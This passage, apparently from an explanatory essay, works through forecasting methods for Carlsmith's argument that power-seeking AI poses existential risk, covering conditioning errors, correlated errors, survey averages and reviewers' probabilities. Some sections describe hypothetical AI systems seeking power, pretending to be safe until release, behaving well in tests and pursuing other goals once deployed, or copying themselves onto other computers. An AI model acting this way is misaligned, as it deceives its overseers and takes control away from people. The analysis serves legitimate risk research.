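| Median | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |

Each forecaster multiplies correctly, but the product of the medians is 0.5% and the median of the products is 4.5%, because A and B are sceptical about different premises. The fivefold gap in the real survey could come from the same effect, from poor conditioning, or from both. Telling these explanations apart requires each forecaster's estimates, which also show whether forecasters who give one premise a high probability tend to do the same for others.

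Whether the superforecasters conditioned properly on the damage premise matters more than the gap. Suppose they thought there was an 80% chance that governments and companies would handle AI competently. With competent handling, a trillion-dollar disaster has a probability of 15%, and such a disaster leads to disempowerment 1% of the time. Without it, the figures are 65% and 21%. The overall probability of damage is then 25%, as in the survey.

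A forecaster who forgot to update would average 1% and 21% using the original weights of 80% and 20% and get 5% for disempowerment, again matching the survey. But once a disaster has happened, the probability of the competent world falls to 48%, and the correct average is 11%. Correcting this mistake would raise the product of the medians from 0.2% to 0.5%, still far below Carlsmith's 5%, so a conditioning error of plausible size explains only a small part of the disagreement.

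The forecasters also answered questions that did not use the six premises. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40% and, if it arrives by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, about twelve times the product of their estimates for the six premises. Much of the difference could come from the later date and the wider definition of catastrophe, so this is weak evidence that using more premises lowered the estimate.

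Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters. He found few of their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also considered the last premise largely an ethical question, where forecasting skill matters less. Still, he took the project as some evidence that his own view was too pessimistic.

Later results have weakened the superforecasters' standing on AI progress. In a separate tournament, they gave probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY tests. Experts in the field gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If the three results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 17 to 1. But better models raise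 all three scores at once, so the true factor is smaller.

This matters most for the first two premises, where the superforecasters' estimates were already above Carlsmith's 2021 figures. Their low estimate depends on how the world would respond to misaligned AI, and test scores provide little evidence about that. They have remained optimistic. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports that a survey in May and June 2026 found a median probability of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and 2.4% by 2100.

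### How to check a chain of premises

Before multiplying, a forecaster can catch many of these errors with the following checks. They work for Carlsmith's premises and for separate probabilities of capability, planning and awareness.

1. Write down a direct estimate of the final outcome first. Once the staged numbers are on the page, the direct estimate tends to follow them.

2. For each premise, describe the world in which all the earlier ones came true, including what made them true. Then cross out any reason for doubt that no longer applies in that world. By the time Carlsmith's argument reaches alignment, for instance, the possibility that specialised tools do all the important work has already had its effect at premise 2.

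3. Pay most attention to the steps after an improbable premise. Carlsmith expected small failures to give plenty of warning before any trillion-dollar disaster. If the disaster happens anyway, people must have responded badly to the warnings, and that makes a bad response to the disaster itself more likely.

4. Estimate in another order. Capability at 65% and planning at 95% given capability have a joint probability of 62%. Starting with planning at 80%, the same total requires capability to be 77% likely given planning. A forecaster who instead says 65% gets 52%, and has failed to condition in at least one direction.

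5. Merge two neighbouring premises and estimate them as one. If the result is well above the product, the separate figures may be too cautious. If it is well below, the merged version may be hiding a condition.

6. Compare the product with the direct estimate and look for the number responsible for any difference. Small changes can be enough. Raising Carlsmith's first five probabilities to 74%, 92%, 46%, 74% and 46% brings his total from 5% to 10%.

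If no single number explains the difference, the forecaster has to decide how far to trust each method. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gave 60% of the weight to an outside estimate, the superforecasters' 0.88%, and 40% to its own 42.22%. Its author admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and had used 80% the year before. An 80% weight would have combined the same two estimates into 9.1%.

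## Running a sensitivity analysis when judgement errors are correlated

Carlsmith and the superforecasters gave the same premises very different probabilities, and Carlsmith was unsure of his own. A sensitivity analysis recomputes an estimate with different inputs to see how much it changes. How much a multiplied estimate changes depends on whether the errors in its inputs go in the same direction. The main published analyses of Carlsmith's argument assume the errors are unrelated.

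### Dependent events and correlated errors

Conditional probabilities account for dependence between events, such as the rain and the late bus in the earlier example. Correlated errors come from the person making the estimate. Suppose a visitor asks a resident how often it rains and how often the bus is late when it rains. If the resident exaggerates everything bad about the town, both figures will be too high. A visitor who gets the rainfall from the weather service and the delays from the bus company has no reason to expect the two errors to match, even though rain delays the buses just as much.

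Similarly, Carlsmith could have accounted perfectly for how the difficulty of alignment affects the chance of damage and still have set all his probabilities too low, perhaps because he overestimated how well institutions handle new dangers.

An identity that holds for any two uncertain quantities, x and y, gives the effect on a product:

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

E is the average over all the values a quantity might have. The covariance, cov(x, y), is the average, over all possible cases, of the product of two differences: x minus its average, and y minus its average. It is positive if x tends to be above its average when y is above its own.

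Suppose a disaster requires two premises to be true. A forecaster thinks the right probability for each, with the second conditional on the first, is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Each probability averages 50% however the errors are related, so only their covariance changes the average product.

| Errors in the two premises | Possible products | Covariance | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
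| Independent | 4%, 16%, 16%, 64% | 0 | 25% |
| Always in the same direction | 4%, 64% | +0.09 | 34% |
| Always in opposite directions | 16% | −0.09 | 16% |

A forecaster who conditions correctly has already included the covariance. If the errors always go in the same direction, the forecaster is really choosing between a dangerous picture of the world and a safe one. The dangerous picture made the first premise four times as likely, so once that premise comes true, the dangerous picture has a probability of 80%. The second premise then has a probability of

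0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 68%

and the product is 50% × 68% = 34%. Adding the covariance to this would count it twice. The correction matters when an analyst averages each premise separately, which is what happens with ranges, random sampling and group averages.

The effect grows with the number of premises. With six premises like these, independent errors give an average product of 1.6%, and errors that always go in the same direction give 13.1%.

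### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith's range of about 1% to 40% comes from setting every premise low and then every premise high, which treats the errors as perfectly correlated. He gives only the totals, but low values of 50%, 70%, 25%, 50%, 25% and 90% would produce the 1%, and high values of 85%, 95%, 75%, 90%, 75% and 98% would produce the 40%.

Carlsmith also drew the premises' probabilities at random from ranges. He reports that this narrows the spread of totals but misses some kinds of correlation. If each probability is equally likely to take its low or high value, and the draws are independent, all six come out low in only one run out of 64. A forecaster who believes that one mistaken view of the world could make all six probabilities wrong at once should expect that result far more often.

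With the illustrative values above, the estimate averages 9.2% when the six premises are drawn independently and 20.5% when they all move together, a difference due entirely to the correlation. Both averages are above Carlsmith's 5% because the high values are further from his best guesses than the low ones are.

### Froolow's survey

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow surveyed 42 readers of a blog and two online forums where people often discuss AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's argument, but Froolow's model assumed that advanced AI would be invented, set no 2070 deadline, and included a question to remove cases in which people deliberately use AI to destroy humanity. The results are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

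Froolow ran 5,000 simulations. Each one multiplied together a randomly chosen answer to each of the six questions, so a single run could combine one respondent's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment. Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

Froolow's headline figure was much lower, at 1.6%. It is the geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each of n probabilities p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability. This average gives a lot of weight to values very close to 0% or 100%. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50%, 99% and 99.99% is 83%, while the geometric mean of odds is 99%.

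Froolow admitted that the sampling method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the first advanced AI were a simulation of a human brain, the route that made AI possible might also make alignment easy. Sampling the probability of advanced AI and the difficulty of alignment independently would miss that link.

One reader illustrated the problem with two forecasters, one who gives all six premises 10% and another who gives them all 99%. The first forecaster's total is one in a million and the second's is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. Drawing each premise's probability from either forecaster at random gives every premise an average of 54.5% and a total of 2.6%. Of the 64 possible combinations, 62 are views that neither forecaster holds.

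### Where the 18.7% came from

Froolow contrasted the 1.6% with a "naïve" estimate of 18.7%, which was meant to show what the survey implied if one ignored uncertainty. The 18.7% is the product of six geometric means of odds, one for each question, so the more than tenfold drop to 1.6% does not simply measure the effect of allowing for uncertainty. Other figures that Froolow calculated in reply to readers make it possible to separate the causes of the drop.

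| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each question, then multiply the six averages | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Draw the six answers independently, multiply them, then average the products | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each respondent's own six answers, then average the products | about 17.3% | about 2.3% |

Independent draws have no covariance, so the first two arithmetic means should be equal. They nearly are, and missing answers and chance can account for the small difference. The fall from 18.7% to 9.65% therefore comes from changing the kind of average used for each question, not from independent resampling. Quite a few respondents gave answers above 99%, and these raise the geometric mean of odds much more than the arithmetic mean.

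Independent resampling explains the difference between 17.3% and 9.65%. Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the arithmetic mean by almost 80%, because people who gave high answers to some questions tended to give high answers to others. Froolow instead compared 2.3% with 1.6% and judged that an error of about 50% would not undermine the conclusion, given how uncertain the inputs were. It is a coincidence that 17.3% is close to 18.7%.

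A few very low answers also pulled down the headline estimate. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Which average a bet should follow

A reader who worked at the FTX Foundation argued that decisions should follow the arithmetic mean, using the example of a player who wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. The player's chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%.

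If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the player gains $5 per game on average. The geometric mean of odds puts the chance of winning at 9%. At that probability the player would lose $11 per game on average, so a player who trusted the estimate would turn down a good bet.

The same reasoning shows that 1.6% is too low as a probability of catastrophe, even on Froolow's own simulations. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5% to the overall probability.

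Froolow replied that the spread of results matters more than any average, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies. Houses in an area might have an average 10% chance of catching fire each year, but if a bad electrician wired some of them, the risk might be 50% for those houses and 1% for the rest. An owner who finds out who wired their house can use that to decide whether to sell.

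That is a good argument for research that could tell the two kinds of world apart, but weaker support for the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world. The electrician either wired the house or did not, whereas Froolow's spread comes from shuffling people's survey answers. Someone who is sure that the chance of survival is 50% and someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99% would both answer 50%, so the spread of answers does not show how the risk varies between possible worlds.

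### Adding a race against time

In a later essay, Froolow kept the survey but changed the structure of the model. Carlsmith's argument leaves out the possibility that researchers solve alignment before a catastrophe can happen. In Froolow's revised model, an AI catastrophe occurs only if it comes before both a solution to alignment and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. This change lowered the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

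This time Froolow fixed the probability of each step at its arithmetic mean and sampled only the dates, so the starting figure is close to the earlier 9.65% and about six times the 1.6% headline figure.

The survey's median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment, so a model that used only the medians would always put the catastrophe first. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution to come first. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to work on alignment.

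The result still depends on how the dates are linked. Suppose two respondents both expect a catastrophe before a solution to alignment, one in 2040 and 2045, the other in 2080 and 2085. If the computer draws the two dates separately, it will pair the 2080 catastrophe with the 2045 solution a quarter of the time, putting the solution first. Froolow drew dates at random from the survey, so part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% could have come from combinations like this.

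Some of the reduction is also not reassuring, because it comes from cases where an unrelated disaster happened before an AI catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred.

### Wider uncertainty and the average risk

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project's interactive version of Carlsmith's argument. The team replaced each of his six probabilities with a range of values and widened the ranges step by step. The median overall estimate fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved.

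In the two-premise example, a forecaster who is certain that each premise is 50% likely gets a total of 25%. If each probability is instead equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the other, the possible totals are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Their median is 16%, but their mean is still 25%. A total is large only when every premise has a high value, so widening the ranges produces many small totals and a few large ones that keep the mean up.

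The mean in the MTAIR model fell very slightly because the team kept the median of each premise fixed as its range widened. They report that the model's mean does not change at all if the mean of each premise is fixed instead.

The team explains why a similar method gives a real result in another field. Froolow borrowed the sampling method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that humans have found no alien civilisations although the galaxy seems to have room for many. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there were 10 billion civilisations or none. The average would be 5 billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none. The spread matters for the Fermi question because the aim is to find the probability that the number is zero, whereas Carlsmith wants the probability of a catastrophe, which the mean gives directly.

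Being less certain is no reason to think the world is safer. If the model multiplies the conditions for survival instead of those for catastrophe, the median probability of survival falls, which implies greater danger.

However, the mean stayed flat only because the model treats the errors in the six premises as independent. The team says the covariances are probably not zero, but the model does not include them. If they are positive, greater uncertainty raises the mean, as in the two-premise example, from 25% to 34%.

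### What the reviewers' numbers imply

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Nine gave a probability for each of the six premises. The table lists their answers and Carlsmith's, along with the product for each person.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
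| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
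| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |

The averages below are new calculations from these numbers, not figures from Carlsmith or Open Philanthropy. The mean of the ten products is 10.6%. Multiplying the six column averages gives only 5.6%, which is also what independent resampling would give on average. Ignoring the correlation between each person's answers therefore cuts the estimate almost in half.

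Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for part of the gap. Their column averages are 51.0% and 52.0%, which multiply to 26.5%. If each person's two answers are multiplied first, the average is 33.4%. The difference is the covariance, 0.069:

0.265 + 0.069 = 0.334

Using 33.4% in place of 26.5% raises the 5.6% to 7.0%, and the links among the other premises supply the rest.

Conditioning on each premise in turn gives the same 10.6%. Someone who starts out trusting all ten people equally should, after assuming that a premise is true, give more weight to those who thought it likely. The second column of averages uses these updated weights.

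| Premise | Plain average | Average after reweighting for the earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Incentives | 68.5% | 65.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 51.0% | 58.8% |
| Damage | 58.3% | 66.0% |
| Disempowerment | 52.0% | 70.8% |
| Catastrophe | 84.9% | 94.0% |
| Product | 5.6% | 10.6% |

The estimate for disempowerment changes most. It is conditional on a trillion-dollar disaster, which Kokotajlo and Lifland considered much more likely than most of the others did, so their combined weight has risen from 20% to 54% by this step, and Thorstad's has fallen almost to zero.

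Those two reviewers were above the group average on every premise, and they contribute about 70% of the 10.6%. Without them, the mean of the products is 4.0% and the product of the means is 3.0%. The covariance is still positive, but it raises the estimate by a third instead of nearly doubling it. Removing Thorstad instead gives 11.8% and 7.5%, respectively.

Ten people's estimates are not enough to establish the true risk or measure the correlation precisely. The group is also selected, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask and three other reviewers did not give all six numbers. Of those three, Nate Soares put the total above 77%, and the other two put it at 2% and below 0.001%. The average total stated by all twelve reviewers and Carlsmith is about 16%, so the choice of people matters at least as much as the covariance.

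### A second group of forecasters

The superforecasters are a useful comparison because Good Judgment did not recruit them for their interest in AI safety. Carlsmith's post *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* shares a public spreadsheet of the first-round forecasts they made alone. Twenty of the 21 gave a usable number for every premise.

The mean of their products is 1.5%, and the product of their means is 0.9%. The ratio is not far below the reviewers', but it depends on two people whose products were 16% and 8%. Without them, the mean of the products is 0.3% and the product of the means is 0.5%, so the covariance effect turns negative. Among the remaining members, there is no sign that a high answer to one question goes with high answers to the rest. An analyst should therefore not assume that every group's errors have the strong positive correlation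 that the reviewers' answers suggest.

In the final round, the product of the group's medians was well below its stated total. In the first round, however, the medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.9%, above the 0.3% median of the stated totals.

More than half of the twenty respondents gave an overall probability that matched the product of their premise probabilities, apart from rounding. Two gave far higher totals than their premises implied, 15% rather than 0.4% and 5% rather than 0.007%. Those two may have distrusted the multiplication or counted routes to disaster that the premises leave out.

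### Why one person's errors go together

In *Multiple stages of fallacy*, Aron T calculated the correlations between the reviewers' answers to each pair of premises, using log odds instead of probabilities. Most were positive. Aron T warned against putting much trust in this result, partly because the correlations are not independent of one another, so ordinary significance tests do not apply.

Aron T's explanation is that people judge many premises with the same few rules of thumb. Someone who believes that technologies often advance in sudden jumps may give higher probabilities to the premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment, because they expect alignment to fail when AI systems improve abruptly and a misaligned system to take over before anyone can react. Someone who believes that society copes badly with powerful incentives may give high probabilities to the premises about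 incentives and damage.

The answers of the ten people in the table fit this explanation. The correlation is 0.91 between their answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and 0.63 between those on incentives and damage. Removing Thorstad, whose answers are the most extreme, lowers these to 0.87 and 0.57. But this does not independently confirm the explanation, because Aron T used the same sample and only treated the incomplete answers differently. Another explanation could be that some reviewers read the definitions more strictly than others, which would also make their answers rise and fall together.

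Shared rules of thumb are hard to correct from the inside, because imagining a surprise rarely changes them. Aron T thinks other people's views can help. A trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on three successive days and loses each time should hesitate before betting against it on Boeing, even if the reasons for each bet were unrelated. Similarly, each premise that comes true is evidence in favour of the people who expected it, as well as evidence about the next premise.

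### How to run the analysis

1. Choose the average before looking at the results. The arithmetic mean gives the probability of catastrophe. The median shows what a typical forecaster believes, which is a different question.

2. Keep each person's answers together. Multiply one person's premises first and average the products afterwards. If some answers are missing, check whether the people who left them out were unusually worried or unusually relaxed.

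3. For a single forecaster, replace separate ranges with a few complete pictures of the world, each with its own probability for every premise. The example below uses three pictures for Carlsmith's last four premises. The weights assume that the first two premises are true, and the middle row has his own 2021 values.

| Picture | Weight | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
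|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 25% | 20% | 45% | 20% | 90% | 1.6% |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 9.9% |
| Worried | 25% | 65% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 34.8% |

The weighted average of the products is 14.1%. With 90% for the first two premises together, the estimate of catastrophe is 12.6%.

4. Repeat the calculation with independent errors. Averaging each column of the example and multiplying gives an estimate of 9.4%, compared with 8.9% for Carlsmith's values alone. Of the total rise from 8.9% to 12.6%, 0.5 percentage points come from slightly higher averages and 3.2 points from the correlation. Both calculations are worth reporting, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the errors are correlated.

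5. Change the weights. In the example, raising the worried picture to 35% and lowering the relaxed one to 15% increases the estimate from 12.6% to 15.6%. If a small change in the weights matters more than any change in a single premise, research should concentrate on evidence that could tell the pictures apart.

6. Remove the most extreme people or pictures, at both ends and then one end at a time. The reviewers' estimate falls from 10.6% to 4.0% without the two most worried people, so any report of the 10.6% should mention how much depends on them.

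7. Change the structure as well as the numbers. Allow for events that could happen in a different order, such as a solution to alignment arriving before a catastrophe. Keep each forecaster's dates together, for the same reason as the probabilities.

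## Deciding whether separating the properties should lower the total

Adding premises to a list nearly always lowers the product of their probabilities, whatever the new premises are. Separating the three properties of an APS system into claims that need not all be true adds premises to Carlsmith's list, so it tends to lower his total. The lower total is an improvement only if the forecaster has learned something that justifies it.

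### Four cases

Suppose a forecaster gives a 65% chance that AI systems with all three properties will exist, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. The total is 6.5%. The forecaster then separates the properties, which can have four outcomes.

1. The forecaster splits the 65% into parts. Capability gets 80%, planning gets 90% given capability, and awareness gets 90% given both. These multiply to 65% again, so the total stays at 6.5%, as it should, because the forecaster has learned nothing. If the new figures are 80%, 75% and 75%, the product is only 45% and the total drops to 4.5%. Perhaps the old 65% hid a conjunction, because the forecaster was picturing capable machines and never asked whether they would plan. Or perhaps the new figures are under-conditioned, and 75% is the chance of planning in general, not in futures with advanced capability.

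2. The forecaster finds evidence that a property is rarer than expected. If only 60% of futures with advanced capability have planning, the joint probability falls to 43% and the total to 4.3%. This fall is legitimate.

3. The forecaster discovers that catastrophe doesn't require one of the properties. Suppose systems without strategic awareness can also be dangerous. Capability and planning occur together in 72% of futures, so about 7 in 100 futures lack only awareness. If those have a 4% chance of catastrophe, they add 0.3 percentage points and the total rises to 6.8%.

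4. The forecaster adds a property that a later premise already covers. Suppose the 10% came from thinking that half of these systems would have stable goals, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if they did and none if they didn't. Adding a separate 50% for goal stability gives 65% × 50% × 10% = 3.2%, which counts the same doubt twice. Once stability has its own factor, the 10% has to go up to 20%, and the total returns to 6.5%.

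| What the forecaster does | Probability of the properties | Catastrophe if they are present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with one figure for all three | 65% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Splits it and conditions properly | 65% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Splits it and forgets to condition | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Learns that planning is rarer | 43% | 10% | 4.3% |
| Learns that awareness is not essential | 65% | 10% | 6.8%, with 0.3 points from other futures |
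| Adds goal stability and changes nothing else | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Adds goal stability and adjusts the later figure | 32% | 20% | 6.5% |

If separating the properties lowers the total, the forecaster can look for the reason by describing a future in which AI systems become capable but do not plan. If that future surprises them, their original estimate probably didn't account for it.

Merging properties follows the same rule as splitting them. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's work, proposed a shorter definition of an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include a system that can work out such plans but has no objective to pursue with them. The shorter definition covers more systems, so a forecaster who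 adopts it can't reuse the 65%.

### Goal stability as an extra factor

Goal stability is not part of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, so his first two probabilities don't include it. It should have its own factor only if catastrophe requires it and his later premises don't already account for it.

Carlsmith came close to requiring it himself in a later essay, which lists what an AI must be like to seek power in the way that worries him. One item is "adequate execution coherence", which means that the system carries out its chosen plan without abandoning it for other priorities. An earlier version of the list, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, illustrates a lack of this coherence with a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. Another item is a long enough time horizon. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains nothing by hacking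 into more computers if the hacking takes an hour.

Taking over the world would presumably take time, and an AI whose goals changed from day to day would be bad at carrying out such a plan. Pretending to be safe until release also helps a system only if its goals last until then. And Carlsmith's disempowerment premise requires humans to lose power permanently, whereas a system with short-term aims might give power up once it had what it wanted, as Carlsmith noted in 2021.

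None of this quite requires a system to keep the same objectives across situations and over time. Execution coherence has to last only as long as the plan, which could be short for a very fast and capable system. Goal stability is also separate from time horizon. A chess program has stable goals that never extend beyond the current game, while another system might pursue goals for the next century in one conversation and different goals in another. The damage premise requires only that some deployed systems receive some inputs on which they seek power, and the disempowerment premise concerns the combined effects of all such systems.

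Goal stability may also come with the other properties. Carlsmith lists preventing changes to one's own objectives among the things most planners would find useful, because an agent whose objectives change is less likely to achieve the original ones. A planner that understands its situation therefore has a reason to keep its goals stable. Developers also have a reason to want stable goals, since an agent that drops a week-long project halfway through is less useful. If these arguments are right, goal stability is more likely in APS systems than in AI systems generally, although the measurements described earlier showed no clear increase in stability with scale.

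So catastrophe probably needs goals that last as long as a plan, but not full goal stability. The time horizon is less certain. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future, and many jobs people want done are short. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* calls the usual assumption about time horizons a weak point in the classic arguments.

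Carlsmith already takes account of much of this in his 2021 premises. In explaining his 40% for alignment difficulty, he says that a system's safety in use depends partly on the time horizon of its objectives. He doubts that many systems would pretend to be safe, partly because they would have to care enough about the future to want to be released. He also cites limited time horizons as one reason for giving the damage premise a 35% chance of failing.

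Adding a 60% factor for goal stability, the figure in the earlier four-property example, would cut his 5.1% to 3.1% and count these doubts twice. The proper way to separate it is to split the later figures as well. His probabilities for alignment difficulty and damage multiply to 26%. Suppose the figure is only 10% for systems with unstable goals. To keep the average at 26%, it must be about 37% for systems with stable ones:

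0.60 × 0.367 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.26

The futures with stable goals then contribute 4.3% to the total and the futures with unstable goals 0.8%, which add up to 5.1% again.

Disempowerment is the one premise whose probability the new property might change. In explaining his 40% estimate for it, Carlsmith discusses how fast AI develops and whether the world responds in time, but not whether the systems would keep pursuing the same goals. A forecaster who thinks he overlooked this could lower the 40% to 35%, for example, which brings the total to 4.5%.

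Unstable goals could also make alignment harder. Developers judge a system by how it behaves in testing, and if its objectives shift with circumstances, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Such a system could pass every test without deceiving anyone and then pursue different goals once deployed. A forecaster who lowers the estimate for the disempowerment premise because goals might be unstable should consider raising the estimate for alignment difficulty for the same reason.

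### Specialised systems and collections of modules

A critic can also argue that planning and awareness will be rare because useful AI won't need them. As *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises it, Eric Drexler's model of "Comprehensive AI Services" suggests that superintelligence could come from narrow, task-specific systems instead of general agents. Separate tools would handle translation, protein design and route planning, and none would have aims beyond its task.

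Evidence that capable AI often lacks planning or strategic awareness should lower the total only if the forecaster hasn't allowed for it. Carlsmith's 80% for the incentives premise already does. The remaining 20% covers futures in which systems short of APS are, in his words, "basically the only game in town". These may be specialised tools, or neural networks that don't plan in any sense that helps to predict their behaviour. He expects such systems to be important in the other 80% too. Multiplying by a further 80% for the chance that AI is not specialised would count the same possibility twice and lower his total from 5.1% to 4.1%.

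A forecaster could lower the 80% itself given new evidence for Drexler's picture, such as customers replacing general agents with cheaper sets of narrow tools. A figure of 60% would bring the total to 3.9%. In late 2026, however, the market is moving toward general agents.

Garfinkel's version is harder to classify. He pointed out that humans do engineering collectively. For example, thousands of people with different skills, using many pieces of software, developed the International Space Station. He would bet that automated engineering will also be spread over many distinct parts, so "an AI system" that can do it may be more like an institution than a mind.

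Carlsmith answers, as he does with his automated chief executive, that a collection of modules can plan and be strategically aware as a whole even if no single module has either property. He accepts that being made of modules changes how the whole behaves. In reply to Garfinkel, he wrote that Google is an agent of a kind, but that anyone who tried to predict its behavior as if it were a very large human would be wrong in many cases.

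They disagree about how much safer the collection would be. Garfinkel thinks its faults would come mainly from how people connected the parts, which makes the problem more like understanding a large organisation than like interpreting a neural network. Keeping humans at key points would also be more promising if no single part wanted power. Carlsmith agrees that he would feel better about such a world, but he suspects that if people need machine learning for the basic tasks, much of the thinking will happen inside the modules, where people can't easily follow it. Developers might then have to understand both the connections and the modules.

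The dispute is about alignment difficulty, since Garfinkel and Carlsmith both gave the incentives premise 80%. Garfinkel gave alignment difficulty only 15%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, for reasons that include doubts about instrumental convergence as well as modularity. Suppose 40% of APS systems are loose collections with an alignment difficulty of 25%, and the rest are unified systems with an alignment difficulty of 50%. The average is 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 40%, which matches Carlsmith's figure. Modularity would lower Carlsmith's estimate only if he had considered unified systems alone, which he hadn't.

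Specialisation can also mean something narrower than what Drexler describes. A system might plan and understand power but be good at only one thing, such as a kind of medical research. It would still be an APS system, so the first two premises would be true, but it would be easier to control than one that could also hack, invest and persuade. Carlsmith recommends this as a safety measure but gives two reasons to doubt that it will be enough. People pay for generality, which is why they carry one phone instead of a separate torch, camera and loudspeaker. One skill can also be enough to do great harm, since a system that can only hack can copy itself onto other computers, and one that can only do biology can design a virus.

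### Catastrophe without all three properties

Carlsmith's estimate is a lower bound because some catastrophes fall outside his premises. In general,

P(catastrophe) = P(all three) × P(catastrophe | all three) + P(not all three) × P(catastrophe | not all three)

and a multiplied estimate gives only the first half of the sum. It is a lower bound in a limited sense. If the six probabilities are right, the true risk is at least 5.1%, but if they are too high, the true risk could be lower.

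The second half includes systems that fall short of the APS definition but seek power anyway. For example, training could teach a system to bring about some outcome in many different circumstances, and the system could keep doing so in a new situation where power helps. This argument doesn't require showing that the system was planning. Carlsmith thinks it is weaker than the argument from planning, especially if training also punished visible attempts to gain power. A system might also value power for its own sake, perhaps because gaining power went along with success in training, but he treats this as a side issue.

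Garfinkel's review gives a reason to think these routes are less likely. Without planning, a system has to learn by trying things in the real world. He imagines a Bond villain who can't plot and has to learn to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bicycle. Someone would notice the early attempts and stop them. Planning lets a system fail out of sight, in simulation, and makes its behaviour harder to oversee even if it adds nothing to what the system could eventually learn to do.

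Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for all routes to catastrophe that break a premise. Even if all of that risk came from the 48% of futures in which at least one of his first two premises fails, the average risk there would be only about 2% to 4%, against 9.9% in the others. He also says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that any of the premises was false.

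These routes reduce the effect of correlation among the properties. In the first illustrative example, advanced capability had a probability of 65%. All three properties were present in 41.6% of futures under independence and in 60.5% with a common cause. That leaves 23.4% of futures with advanced capability but not all three properties under independence, and 4.5% with a common cause. Suppose those partial futures carry a 3% risk.

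| Assumption | From futures with all three | From futures with capability but not all three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.1% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Common cause | 6.0% | 0.1% | 6.1% |

The gap between the two assumptions shrinks from 1.9 percentage points to 1.3. The more dangerous a partial set of properties is, the less it matters whether the properties occur together.

### Thorstad's attack on power-seeking

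The philosopher David Thorstad, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, challenges a later part of the chain in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He disputes the alignment difficulty premise and the claim in the damage premise that deployed systems will seek power. Both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same useful things, especially power.

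Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The argument for catastrophe requires the last claim, but Thorstad thinks the argument's defenders have mostly supported the others. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

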